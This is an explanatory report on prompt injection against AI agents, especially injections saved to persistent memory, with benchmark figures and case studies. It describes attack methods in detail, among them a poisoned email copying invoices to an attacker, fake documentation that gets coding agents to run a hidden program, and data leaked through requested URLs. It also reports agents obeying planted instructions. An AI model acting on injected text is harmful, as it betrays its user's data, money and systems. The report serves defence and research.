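# Prompt injection against AI agents with persistent memory and stored user preferences

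## What is prompt injection, and how does an agent remember?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. An outsider puts text where the model will process it, and the model acts on that text as though the user or the developer had written it. In a plain chatbot, the result is usually a bad answer. Agents are language models that use tools such as email, a browser or a file system to carry out tasks for a user. Prompt injection is more dangerous for them because an agent that follows an outsider's instruction can send a message or delete a file. Many agents also have persistent memory, which keeps information from one session (a single conversation or task) for use in later ones. An outsider's instruction saved in that memory can take effect long after the page or email that carried it is gone.

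### How an agent's context comes together

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. When it predicts, it can use only this sequence, called its context, and what it learned in training. The user's typed request is often a small part of the context. The rest comes from the harness, the ordinary software around the model that assembles the context, runs the tools and manages the memory.

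According to the AI company Anthropic, its programming agent Claude Code loads a file of standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions, the names of available tools and short descriptions of stored procedures into the model's input sequence before the user types anything. The agent then adds the contents of each file it opens. When the sequence approaches the model's limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary and the session continues. An agent that handles email likewise adds the text of each message to the sequence, in the same form as the user's request.

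*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the role tags that harnesses use to separate the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning and the output of tools. The tags also set priority. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the model should treat tool output as information rather than as instructions. Under this scheme, an email is tool output, so an instruction inside it has no authority.

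But the tags are tokens too, and only training makes the model treat them differently from other text. Ye and colleagues tested how well this training works by training small classifiers on models' internal activations. They put identical passages of web text in each kind of tag, so that the classifiers could learn only the tag's effect. They then ran the classifiers on text whose style conflicted with its tag, and the classifications matched the style. For example, passages written like the model's reasoning were classified as reasoning even inside user tags. If this explanation is right, a command on a web page succeeds because it sounds like a user, regardless of its tag.

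In SQL injection, an older attack, an outsider types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers largely solved that problem with parameterised queries, which keep the outsider's text separate from the command so that the database can never run it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models can't make this separation because inside a model there is only a next token to predict. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that delimiters around outside text, role labels and written warnings are good practice but do not create a hard boundary, even together.

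### A theorem about the missing boundary

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved a version of this claim. Their starting point is that a model converts every token into a vector, a list of numbers, by one and the same table. The word "send" gets the same vector whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. Now let an ideal observer look at one of the model's internal representations and guess whether trusted or untrusted text produced it, with both equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate that any observer could reach is

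P* = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of representations lie. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 even the best observer is wrong 5% of the time. The error falls to zero only if there is no overlap at all, and a shared vocabulary guarantees some overlap among the raw vectors. For later layers, where the model has already blended in position and neighbouring words, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not derive it. A reader who doubts the argument should press there.

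The model computes its decisions, including whether to call a tool or write to memory, from weighted sums over positions in the context, so untrusted tokens contribute whenever their weight is above zero. Training covers a finite number of examples, but the same content can be encoded in endlessly many ways, such as with odd characters, in base64, or with meaningless strings added at the end. So no mechanism that works wholly inside the shared pipeline can guarantee that those decisions stay the same when only the encoding of the untrusted text changes.

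That result concerns guarantees, so a model could still resist almost every attack in practice. The property is also narrower than what a user would want, since an agent that obeyed every stranger's request, in any spelling, would satisfy it. The theorem doesn't cover designs that build in the separation, such as separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, or an external policy engine that decides which tool calls and memory writes may go ahead. Pant and colleagues compare the situation to computers that hold code and data in the same memory. Attackers exploited that overlap too, and containing them took roughly three decades of layered defences.

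### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. At first it mostly meant what is now called direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the user, who types something into the chat to override the developer's instructions or make the model reveal them.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in content that the system will retrieve. The person typing, previously assumed to be the attacker, is now the victim. The attacker needs no access to the system, only a way to put text in front of it, such as a web page or an email. The paper gave the first taxonomy and systematic analysis of these attacks, and demonstrated them against Bing's GPT-4 chat and against code-completion tools. In an example from David C, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs,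 and one candidate's CV contains hidden text that tells the model to approve it for interview.

Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, which may have sounded too strong in early 2023, when few assistants could do much beyond answering questions. They also wrote that an injection could persist across sessions if the model copied it into memory, and they pointed to a ChatGPT plugin that could save conversations along with any documents retrieved in them.

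### The forms that memory takes

A new session starts without the context from earlier sessions. Persistent memory carries information over by storing text outside the model and adding some of it to the context later. The model itself does not change. Products and research systems differ considerably in who writes that text, when it is written, and what causes it to be retrieved.

#### Facts and preferences in a chat product

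ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 with saved memories. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026), the model wrote these during the conversation, relying on strong cues such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that reviews past chats and synthesises what seems useful without being asked. The 2026 version bases the whole memory system on this process. Users can also write their own custom instructions.

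According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for remembered context when it is likely to improve a response, and can use that context in web searches as well as in answers. For example, a user who once mentioned being vegetarian should get vegetarian meal suggestions from then on. Depending on the user's plan and region, memory can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, so it can include text written by other people.

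#### Memory files

Coding agents tend to store memory in plain text files. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds. CLAUDE.md holds instructions that the user writes or that a team shares through its code repository, and it loads at the start of every session. Some other coding agents use AGENTS.md for the same purpose. MEMORY.md is part of a set of notes that Claude writes as it works, when it judges that something would be useful in a future conversation. The notes cover the user's preferences, corrections, deadlines and where to find things. Its first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, load at the start of each session. Longer notes are kept in separate files that Claude opens when it needs them.

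The harness delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message, after the developer's system instructions. Anthropic describes the file as context, not enforced configuration. A line in it that forbids an action makes that action less likely, but to block the action for certain, the user has to set up a hook, which is ordinary code that runs regardless of what the model decides.

#### Searchable stores of extracted facts

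Mem0, a memory system that developers can attach to an agent, saves facts without the user having to ask (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025, *Mem0*). It runs on each new pair of messages, typically one from the user and one from the assistant. A language model receives the pair, a running summary and, in the paper's tests, the ten previous messages, and extracts candidate facts. For each candidate, the system fetches the ten most similar stored entries. The model then adds the fact, updates an existing entry, deletes an entry that the fact contradicts, or does nothing.

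Similarity here means closeness between embeddings, the vectors that represent texts. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The agent retrieves entries with the same kind of search, so a question about dinner brings up the entry about avoiding dairy even if the two share no words.

#### Linked notes and graphs

Some systems also store the connections between entries. In the graph version of Mem0, a model turns messages into entities and relationships. For example, the relationship "lives in" connects "Alice" to "San Francisco". When new information conflicts with an old relationship, the system marks the old one invalid but keeps it. To find memories for a later query, the system can start from the entities named in the query and follow their connections, or search for relationships that resemble the query as a whole.

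*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model write a note for each interaction, with the original content, a timestamp, keywords, tags and a short description. The model links the new note to its nearest neighbours in the store and may then rewrite the descriptions and tags of those older notes. At retrieval, the system returns the notes most similar to the current request, usually ten.

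#### Learned procedures

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes factual memory from experience memory and procedural memory. Experience memory records what the agent did on past tasks and how it turned out. Procedural memory holds reusable sets of steps, often called skills. In some agents, such as Nous Research's Hermes, the model writes a skill on its own initiative after a new workflow, a recovery from an error, a correction by the user or simply a success. The agent retrieves the skill when a later task seems to match it. Dash and colleagues regard procedures as a more serious target for an attacker than facts, because procedures direct what the agent does, whereas facts inform its reasoning.

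### Writer, memory, retriever, generator

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, use a notation that fits all of these systems. Let M be the memory and let U be the user's input, made up of a request q and any attached or linked content d. A writer W produces new entries, and the memory becomes

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

In a later session the user makes a new request U′. A retriever R selects entries for it, and a generator G, the language model, produces the answer or action y:

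y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The writer may be the agent's own model calling a memory tool, as in ChatGPT, or a separate manager that monitors the conversation, as in Mem0. The retriever may run a similarity search or load a whole file, as with CLAUDE.md. The union sign is a simplification, since Mem0 can delete entries and A-MEM can rewrite them. The content d is the part an outsider can write.

### The invoice email

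*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of how memory changes an attack. A user has an agent that handles email, and one incoming message contains a false claim that the user wants outgoing invoices copied to an address that belongs to the attacker.

If an agent without persistent memory acts on the false statement in the email and sends an invoice in that session, the attacker gets a copy of one invoice. When the session ends, the agent loses its context, including the false statement.

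With memory, the email is part of d, and W may record in memory that the user wants invoices copied to that address. Three weeks later, the user asks the agent to bill a client. The email is no longer in the context, but R finds the entry about invoices, as a good retriever should, and the harness places it beside the request. G then sends the invoice to the client and a copy to the attacker. The same can happen with every later invoice, without further action by the attacker.

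Each step can fail. W may store nothing from the email, R may return other entries, and G may disregard what it receives or check with the user first. The attack's odds of success also depend on the form of memory. In a file that loads at the start of every session, the false preference is present whatever the user asks for. In a store like Mem0's, it has to resemble the request to be retrieved. In a learned procedure, it might survive as one step in the routine for sending invoices, where it would look like part of the job.

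## How do web pages and messages give an agent instructions?

An attack like the invoice email can succeed once even if the agent has no memory. AI developers mostly measure such attacks, which start and finish in one session. The attacker's text arrives through the same sources the agent reads for its ordinary work.

### Where strangers' text gets in

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* lists emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories and tool responses as sources of indirect injections. These sources differ in who can write to them and how likely the user is to notice an injection.

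Anyone can publish a web page, and many sites let other people add text through reviews, comments or advertisements. Users could spot instructions in the visible text, but someone who asks an agent to compare ten hotels is usually trying to avoid reading ten pages. Hidden text is harder to spot because it can match the background colour, use a tiny font, or sit in labels meant for screen readers. An agent that reads the page's source receives this text along with the rest. An agent that works from screenshots misses most of it but still takes in everything on display, including adverts and text inside images.

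A stranger needs only the user's address to send an email or a calendar invitation. The user may well see the email, but it can hide text in the same ways as a web page, and an agent that sorts the inbox overnight reads it before the user does. Depending on the settings, an event can appear in the calendar before the user accepts the invitation. The calendar view shows a title and a time, but the agent also reads the description, which can be as long as the sender likes.

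Normally, only people with permission to edit or comment can add text to a shared document. But a stranger can share a document of their own, and a colleague can paste in text from elsewhere without reading it closely. Instructions can also sit in comments, speaker notes or hidden spreadsheet rows, where users seldom look.

Tool results go to the agent, and many interfaces show the user little more than that a tool ran. Who can write the text in those results depends on what the tool reports. A support database contains text written by customers, and an error log may contain whatever someone typed to cause the error. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, cites a June 2026 demonstration in which the security firm Tenet hijacked coding agents with fake error reports.

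Instructions in a code repository can come from its maintainers, contributors whose changes they accept, or an intruder who takes over an account. Developers rarely read the libraries they install, and automatic updates install new versions without developers seeing the changes. In May 2026, news broke that the maintainer of jqwik, a testing library for Java, had added an instruction for coding agents to delete its tests and code. According to the AI Now Institute, Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not.

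Users can also deliver the text themselves, for example by pasting a long email thread into the chat. The harness then puts the thread under the user's tag, and nothing marks it as coming from someone else. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists this among the problems developers may have with that model and advises them to mark pasted text.

### A security review that ran a stranger's program

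In a 2026 exploit brief, the AI Now Institute followed one attack from the user's request to the unwanted action. The researchers took a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up geographic coordinates. They added a harmful program, some files that made the program look like a security checker, and a short passage in the documentation that mentioned the checker. The library's own code never called the program.

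They tested Claude Code with three of Anthropic's models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both agents ran in a mode where a classifier lets through the commands it considers safe and holds back the rest. The attack then went as follows:

1. The user asks the agent to carry out security testing on the library.
2. The agent looks through the files and reads the documentation, which enters its context as tool output.
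3. The agent learns that the project has a security checker, and adds running it to its plan.
4. The agent inspects the checker and the files around it, and concludes that it is safe.
5. The agent runs the checker without asking the user, and the attacker's code executes on the user's machine.

Data became an instruction at step 3, when the agent treated the passage as guidance on how to do its own job. The passage was addressed to the project's contributors, and for a reviewer it was only a claim about what the library contains.

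The documentation contained no overt command to the agent because the researchers expected existing safeguards to flag one, as happened when Claude Code read the jqwik instruction. The passage sounded like documentation, and it worked because it offered a sensible way to do what the user had asked. The case therefore doesn't fit well with the theory that injected text succeeds by sounding like the user. A rule against obeying tool output might not have helped, since a good reviewer consults the documentation to find out how to test a project.

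The agent checked the program before running it, but relied on other files that the same attacker had supplied. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether they saw any injection attempts in the code, neither model found one. The attack was designed for Claude Code, and the same attack also worked on Codex.

The institute concludes that using agents to defend software can leave a system less secure, and it warns against government and industry plans to speed up this use. The demonstration shows that the attack can work on widely used products in a standard configuration. It is weaker evidence of how often an attacker would succeed. A careless human reviewer might also have run the checker.

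### What the agent can read and what it can send

The same injection can be trivial or serious depending on the agent's permissions. An agent that reads public pages and has no access to the user's accounts can give bad advice, such as recommending the attacker's hotel. If the agent can also read the user's mailbox, the attacker has something to steal but still needs a way to send the data out.

An agent can leak private data from a mailbox by sending an email or, less obviously, by opening a web page. The server receives the full address that the agent requests, and that address can include text copied from the mailbox. An agent that can open any address can therefore send data out even if it has no tool for sending messages. Removing the agent's access to either the private data or every outgoing channel prevents this theft.

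Other harms, such as deleted files, don't require the agent to send anything to the attacker. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the attacks that the security company Gray Swan uses to test agents aim to steal or destroy data, compromise systems or make unauthorised payments.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that the firm Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Any other extension in the browser could make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Claude for Chrome has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, and it did not check whether a click was real, so another extension could forge one. This attack faked the user's action instead of planting text, but the result was similar because an outsider used the agent's access. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity by default,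 and as critical if the user had let the assistant act without asking, because the assistant then read the data silently.

The geopy attack gave the attacker far more, because a program running on the user's machine can generally read any file the user can read and use the same internet connection. A sandbox, which confines the agent to a restricted part of the machine, reduces the damage. The AI Now Institute warns against relying completely on a sandbox and cites two vulnerabilities recorded in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026, though its own demonstration did not try to escape the sandbox.

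### How often models comply

The earlier standard test was AgentDojo, released in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel service and a bank, with 97 user tasks. Each of its 629 security cases pairs one of those tasks with an attacker's goal and places the attacker's text in something the agent reads while doing the task. The benchmark scores whether the agent completes the user's task and, separately, whether it carries out the attacker's goal.

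Fixed tests can become too easy. OpenAI has retired two of its own injection tests because recent models were scoring near the maximum. Developers now also report results on attacks from Gray Swan's arenas, which are contests where participants try to hijack agents. OpenAI used 1,810 of these attacks, covering coding, other tool use and control of a computer's screen.

The table combines results from several tests. The Gray Swan rates for Claude come from two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures in February 2026 and the Opus 4.8 browser tests in a later article. Where a test allowed several attempts, the rate is the chance that at least one succeeded.

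| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Gray Swan | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Browser, no safeguards | 1 | 31.5% |
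| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, with safeguards | 1 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% |

The number of attempts makes a large difference. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

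1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For Opus 4.5, with p at 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower, especially at a hundred. A likely explanation is that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. Repeated attempts still make an attacker much more likely to succeed.

An agent's vulnerability also depends on its tools. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment, but when it controlled a screen, attacks succeeded in most scenarios within 200 attempts, even with added safeguards such as classifiers that look for injections. The weakness persists in newer models. According to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 is less resistant than the larger models in its family on the Gray Swan test, and most of its remaining vulnerability is in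 graphical computer use.

The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. This is a strong result, though Opus 4.8 with safeguards was already close to zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent encounters, zero out of 129 would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

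Claude Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but according to the same card, it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. On the Gray Swan test, it tied with Fable 5.1 for the lowest attack success rate among the models Anthropic compared, according to 三村 (2026) in *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開 GPT-6 Astra・Opus 5との性能比較、サイバー能力と安全対策を整理*. These results predate the successor to Fable 5.1, which Anthropic describes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

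The table is not enough to conclude that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as GPT-6 Astra. Both tests allowed 15 attempts, but the two companies may have used different selections of attacks, and OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards enabled. The attacks on Astra also came from arenas held in the first half of 2026, before the model's release in September, so they were presumably aimed at older models. An attacker who can study Astra itself might do better.

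GPT-5.6 Sol's results varied widely between tests. TechRepublic reports that an average of 3.77% of attacks succeeded in OpenAI's own indirect tests, which used an automated attacker called GPT-Red. On Gray Swan's attacks, the rate was 27.0% within 15 attempts. In a third test, OpenAI gave the model a browsing task with no internet connection and left a simulated message board in the browser's stored files. Posts on the board urged the agent to do things such as disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs, but OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the figure doesn't indicate how often it would happen in ordinary use. Astra read and engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

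Astra's failure rate on OpenAI's own indirect prompt injection tests is 0.21%. Even that rate could matter, because an attacker can send the same email to many people. If the rate carried over to real inboxes, an email sent to 10,000 agents would produce about 21 successes. TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages measure attempts in its test environments, not the chance of a breach in a real product. The real chance could be higher or lower, depending on the attacker's skill and the agent's permissions.

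For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic highlighted the lowest attack success rate yet seen on Gray Swan's benchmark. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, argues that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that the system card reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Both claims can be true if the model improved on one test and got worse on another, so it is worth looking at the separate results before the headline.

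Each AgentDojo case begins and ends in a single session, and OpenAI's description of its injection tests for Astra includes no case in which an agent reads planted text in one session and acts on it in a later one. A low attack success rate on such tests doesn't show what the same model would do with the text once it was stored as a preference.

### Criminal use

In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing indirect injection tools to use against AI agents. This is evidence of intent, but it does not establish how many attacks criminals have attempted, or that any victim has lost money or data.

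The jqwik instruction went further because the library's own maintainer put it in front of real users' agents. The maintainer was reportedly fed up with people who let AI write their code, so this was sabotage more than crime for profit. Some agents failed to stop the instruction, but that doesn't confirm that anyone lost work.

There is firmer evidence that criminals can get text into places where agents will read it. The AI Now Institute points to two attacks on open-source software in spring 2026. One, called Megalodon, compromised more than 5,500 GitHub repositories. The other compromised Lightning, a library used with the machine-learning framework PyTorch, to steal credentials. The institute cites them as proof that outsiders can alter trusted software, not as cases of prompt injection. But some development teams check software updates automatically, and if an agent does the checking,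 an intruder who can change a library can also choose what that agent reads.

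## Why does memory across sessions change the threat?

An injection confined to a single session stops affecting the agent when that session ends, but one saved to memory can keep working, as in the invoice example, where one email exposed every later invoice. A saved injection is also harder to notice and trace, for several reasons.

### What changes for the attacker and the investigator

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that without persistence, an attacker has to inject the text again for every interaction. With memory, one write can affect every session that loads the entry. The repetition gives the user more chances to notice something odd; for example, a client might ask who the extra recipient on an invoice is. But it also makes the clean-up much larger. Blocking the sender or closing the session doesn't remove the entry, and an investigator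 who finds it has to check every session since it was written.

The attacker also doesn't have to be active when the harm happens. By then, the web page or email account that delivered the injection may be gone, leaving no hostile message to block. An attacker who wants to stay involved can plant an instruction in memory to fetch new commands from a website. Brodt and colleagues call this command and control, a term from malware, and note that it is impossible without persistence. However, the agent has to keep contacting an outside address, which defenders can look for.

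The delay between cause and harm makes the attack harder to detect in both sessions. The agent does nothing harmful when it reads the planted text, so a monitor that watches for harmful actions has nothing to report. When the agent does cause harm in a later session, it has read nothing hostile during that session. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, call this a sleeper attack and warn that defences that inspect what an agent reads during each request may miss it. The user gets no warning either, because the later request can be about an unrelated topic.

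An investigator usually starts from the harmful action and works backwards through the session's log. If the attack came through memory, the investigator can trace the action in that log only as far as a memory entry, because the explanation is in an older session. That session may be weeks old. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which the attacker's text still influenced answers weeks later. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days, the record of the older session may no longer exist.

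Even with complete logs, a memory entry may reveal little about its source. An email has a sender, a date and a subject line, but the memory an agent saves from it may be one sentence about how the user likes invoices handled. Someone who finds that sentence later can't tell from its wording whether the user ever said it, and the user may not remember. Sotiropoulos advises developers to log everything with its provenance, meaning where each piece of information came from. Recording only the session would narrow the search, but the agent may have read twenty documents in that session.

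Finally, the agent retrieves the injected text as part of its own memory. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, warns in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) that an agent may keep treating poisoned memory as legitimate guidance. The harmful action then looks normal. An agent that looks up an address planted by an attacker and sends an invoice there is doing what it would do with a real preference, so a monitor can't simply flag every email that relies on memory.

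Li and colleagues give an example from a simulated online shop. When the attack took place within one request, the model Qwen3.5-Flash asked for confirmation before deleting a product. In another run, the attacker's false product ID had arrived during an earlier request and was still in the conversation. The user then asked the agent to remove a discontinued product, and the agent deleted the wrong one. The user had asked for a deletion and the agent used the right tool, so only the ID could have revealed the attack. An investigator might well mistake this for an ordinary error by the agent.

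Users can't rely on a failed task to warn them of an attack either. In the same tests, Gemini-3-Flash completed 65.2% of users' tasks while under attack, and 55.6% of the attacks on it succeeded.

### The comparison with cross-site scripting

Security researchers often explain the difference by analogy with cross-site scripting, an attack on websites that has a reflected and a stored form. In both forms, a website sends the attacker's script to a visitor's browser, which runs it with the visitor's access to that site.

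In the reflected form, the script is part of the visitor's request, typically inside a link that the attacker has persuaded the visitor to click. The site copies part of the request, including the script, into the page, for example to show which search term found no results. A visitor who arrives by an ordinary link gets a clean page. In the stored form, the attacker posts the script as a comment and the site saves it in its database. Everyone who later opens the page receives the script, even through an ordinary link.

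*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary indirect injection to reflected cross-site scripting and memory-based injection to stored cross-site scripting. The two stored attacks are alike in that the harmful text comes from a place the victim already trusts and stays there until someone removes it. But a comment on a website can reach thousands of visitors, whereas a personal memory usually affects one user many times. A memory file shared by a whole team is closer to the website comment because it can affect many people.

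A planted memory takes effect less predictably than a script on a web page. A browser runs code by fixed rules, so a script that works on a page today will work there tomorrow if neither the page nor the browser changes. A model interprets text, and the same memory can change its behaviour in one session and have no effect in the next. A tester who fails to trigger a planted memory once has therefore learned little about whether it can work.

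As with SQL injection, the fixed rules also give developers a reliable repair that has no counterpart for language models. Whenever the site builds a page, developers can convert the characters that mark the start of a script into harmless equivalents. This works for both reflected and stored scripts because it doesn't depend on where the text came from.

A planted memory can also survive a complete paraphrase, while a script usually stops working if it loses a few characters. The paraphrase may even remove odd wording that would have made a reader suspicious. The memory doesn't need to contain a command. A false statement about which bank account belongs to a supplier can do the damage by itself, whereas a browser would only display it.

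### More stages, more chances to fail

Memory also adds obstacles for the attacker. An immediate attack succeeds if the agent reads the text and acts on it, whereas the invoice attack could fail when the agent writes the memory, retrieves it or uses it. If each of these three stages succeeded 80% of the time, the whole attack would succeed in about 51% of attempts.

In a June 2026 experiment on "cross-session stored prompt injection", researchers measured the stages separately. They tested five models: GLM-5.1, GPT-5 mini, MiniMax-M2.7, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each run started in a fresh sandbox with an adversarial request, after which the agent might write to a designated store. The researchers then ended the session, discarded the conversation, kept only the sandbox's state, and started a new session with a clean request. They ran every case three times.

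They compared the stored state before and after the first session, traced whether the planted text had entered the second session's context, and checked the final answer or tool call. A language model judged the results that fixed rules couldn't, and it agreed with human reviewers on over 98% of a random sample.

Let N be the number of valid attempts. The agent stores the text in N_W of them, the text enters the later context in N_I of those, and it achieves the attacker's goal in N_A of those. Then

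end-to-end success = (N_W / N) × (N_I / N_W) × (N_A / N_I) = N_A / N

The three fractions are write success, the retrieval rate and the use rate. Across all models and scenarios, end-to-end success averaged 41.9%.

Two models could have similar overall attack success rates even though the attack mostly failed at storage on one and at use on the other. In the e-commerce scenario, GLM-5.1 stored the injected text in 37.0% of attempts, but nearly everything it stored was later retrieved and worked. Llama-3.1-8B stored the text in 96.3% of attempts and had a use rate of 39.6%, so its end-to-end success rate can't have been above about 38%. A check on memory writes would have far fewer injections to stop with GLM-5.1, but any it missed would almost certainly do harm.

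Attacks also failed for different reasons at each stage. Explicit refusals accounted for 71.3% of failed writes, which suggests that the models often recognised the attack. Of the failed retrievals, 79.4% happened because the agent never searched its memory. The agent would have missed a genuine memory too, so these failures were more luck than defence. Stores that load automatically had a retrieval rate of 100%, against roughly 50% for stores that the agent has to search. If a memory file loads at the start of every session, the attacker in effect has only two stages to pass.

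The attacker's goal mattered even more. Attempts to plant false facts succeeded end to end 73.6% of the time on average, compared with 35.5% for attempts to change the agent's actions and 6.8% for attempts to bias its choices between options. The last rate was low mainly because the model kept to its existing criteria. So a planted preference for one brand may do little when the user has asked for the cheapest product, while a planted false claim about prices could work much better.

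The researchers also ran four freely available injection filters on the attacks, which caught between 0% and 14.8% of them in the first session and between 0.4% and 36.2% in the second, when the stored text came back. The best filter missed most attacks in both sessions but caught more in the second, so attacks aren't always harder to detect in the later session.

These figures show that the chain can work, but they are a poor estimate of how often an ordinary email would start it. The first session's request was itself adversarial, and an attacker who can only put text in a web page may find it harder to write to memory. Gadgil and colleagues found it difficult to make Claude Code and Codex overwrite their own memory files using outside content. They tried this only in an initial exploration, and their main experiments started with the harmful text already in the files. Even so, writing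 to memory may be a serious obstacle for attackers in some products.

Li and colleagues tested whether memory attacks succeed less often than immediate ones. They built 1,896 test cases with simulated tools, in which each attack had an immediate version and versions that went through stored state. The table shows average success across seven models. Skills are reusable procedures that some agents store.

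| What the planted text did | Immediate | Through memory | Through a skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a harmful instruction | 8.8% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Gave an instruction that first required information from the user | 0.5% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| Supplied false information | 14.1% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Attacks through memory have more stages than immediate attacks, but they worked better in every row. This is consistent with the arithmetic because those stages are different from the single step of an immediate attack. A model that won't obey a stranger's instruction now may still save it, and may obey it once it comes back as memory. When harmful instructions were sent through memory, the agents wrote to memory in 84.1% of runs. GPT-5.4 carried out 3.7% of the immediate attacks with such instructions and 35.2% of those that went through memory.

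The averages hide large differences. Qwen3.5-Flash followed harmful instructions at the same rate, 3.7%, whether they were immediate or came through memory. Llama-3.3-70B never followed one that came through a skill. The tools and some of the users were simulated, but in a smaller test in OpenCode, a real coding agent with working files and databases, attacks succeeded about 40% of the time overall against both models tested.

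An attacker who has got past the write stage can also fail more than once. Let w be write success, r the retrieval rate and u the use rate. If later sessions are alike and independent, the chance of at least one success in n of them is

w × (1 − (1 − ru)ⁿ)

With w at 50% and ru at 40%, the attack succeeds in 20% of attempts after one later session and in 46% after five. The success rate can never exceed 50%, because text that the agent didn't store can't affect later sessions.

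Li and colleagues took attacks that had failed even though Qwen3.5-Plus had saved the harmful instruction in memory, and sent one more ordinary request in a fresh session. Success among stored attacks rose from 41.0% to 85.6%, with nothing new planted. The formula, which assumes that sessions are independent, would have predicted about 65%. For instructions stored in skills, the rate rose only from 27.2% to 28.6%. The sessions were evidently not independent, and how much a second session helps the attack depends on where the instruction is stored.

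### Is memory poisoning only a later phase of prompt injection?

Some security researchers would say that none of this is a new kind of attack. Brodt and colleagues divide injection attacks into seven stages, with prompt injection first and persistence fourth. On this view, memory poisoning is an optional step that an attacker takes after getting in. Of the 36 incidents and studies they list, 17 involved persistence, and only six of those used a kind that did not depend on a later search retrieving the text.

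The standard catalogues classify memory poisoning differently. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American research organisation MITRE, places *Memory* under a broader technique, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, which also covers text that stays in one conversation thread. *Memory* describes direct and indirect prompt injection as ways to plant a memory. OWASP's list for agents separates memory and context poisoning (ASI06) from agent goal hijacking (ASI01). SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications still has prompt injection in first place, and none of its ten categories is named after memory.

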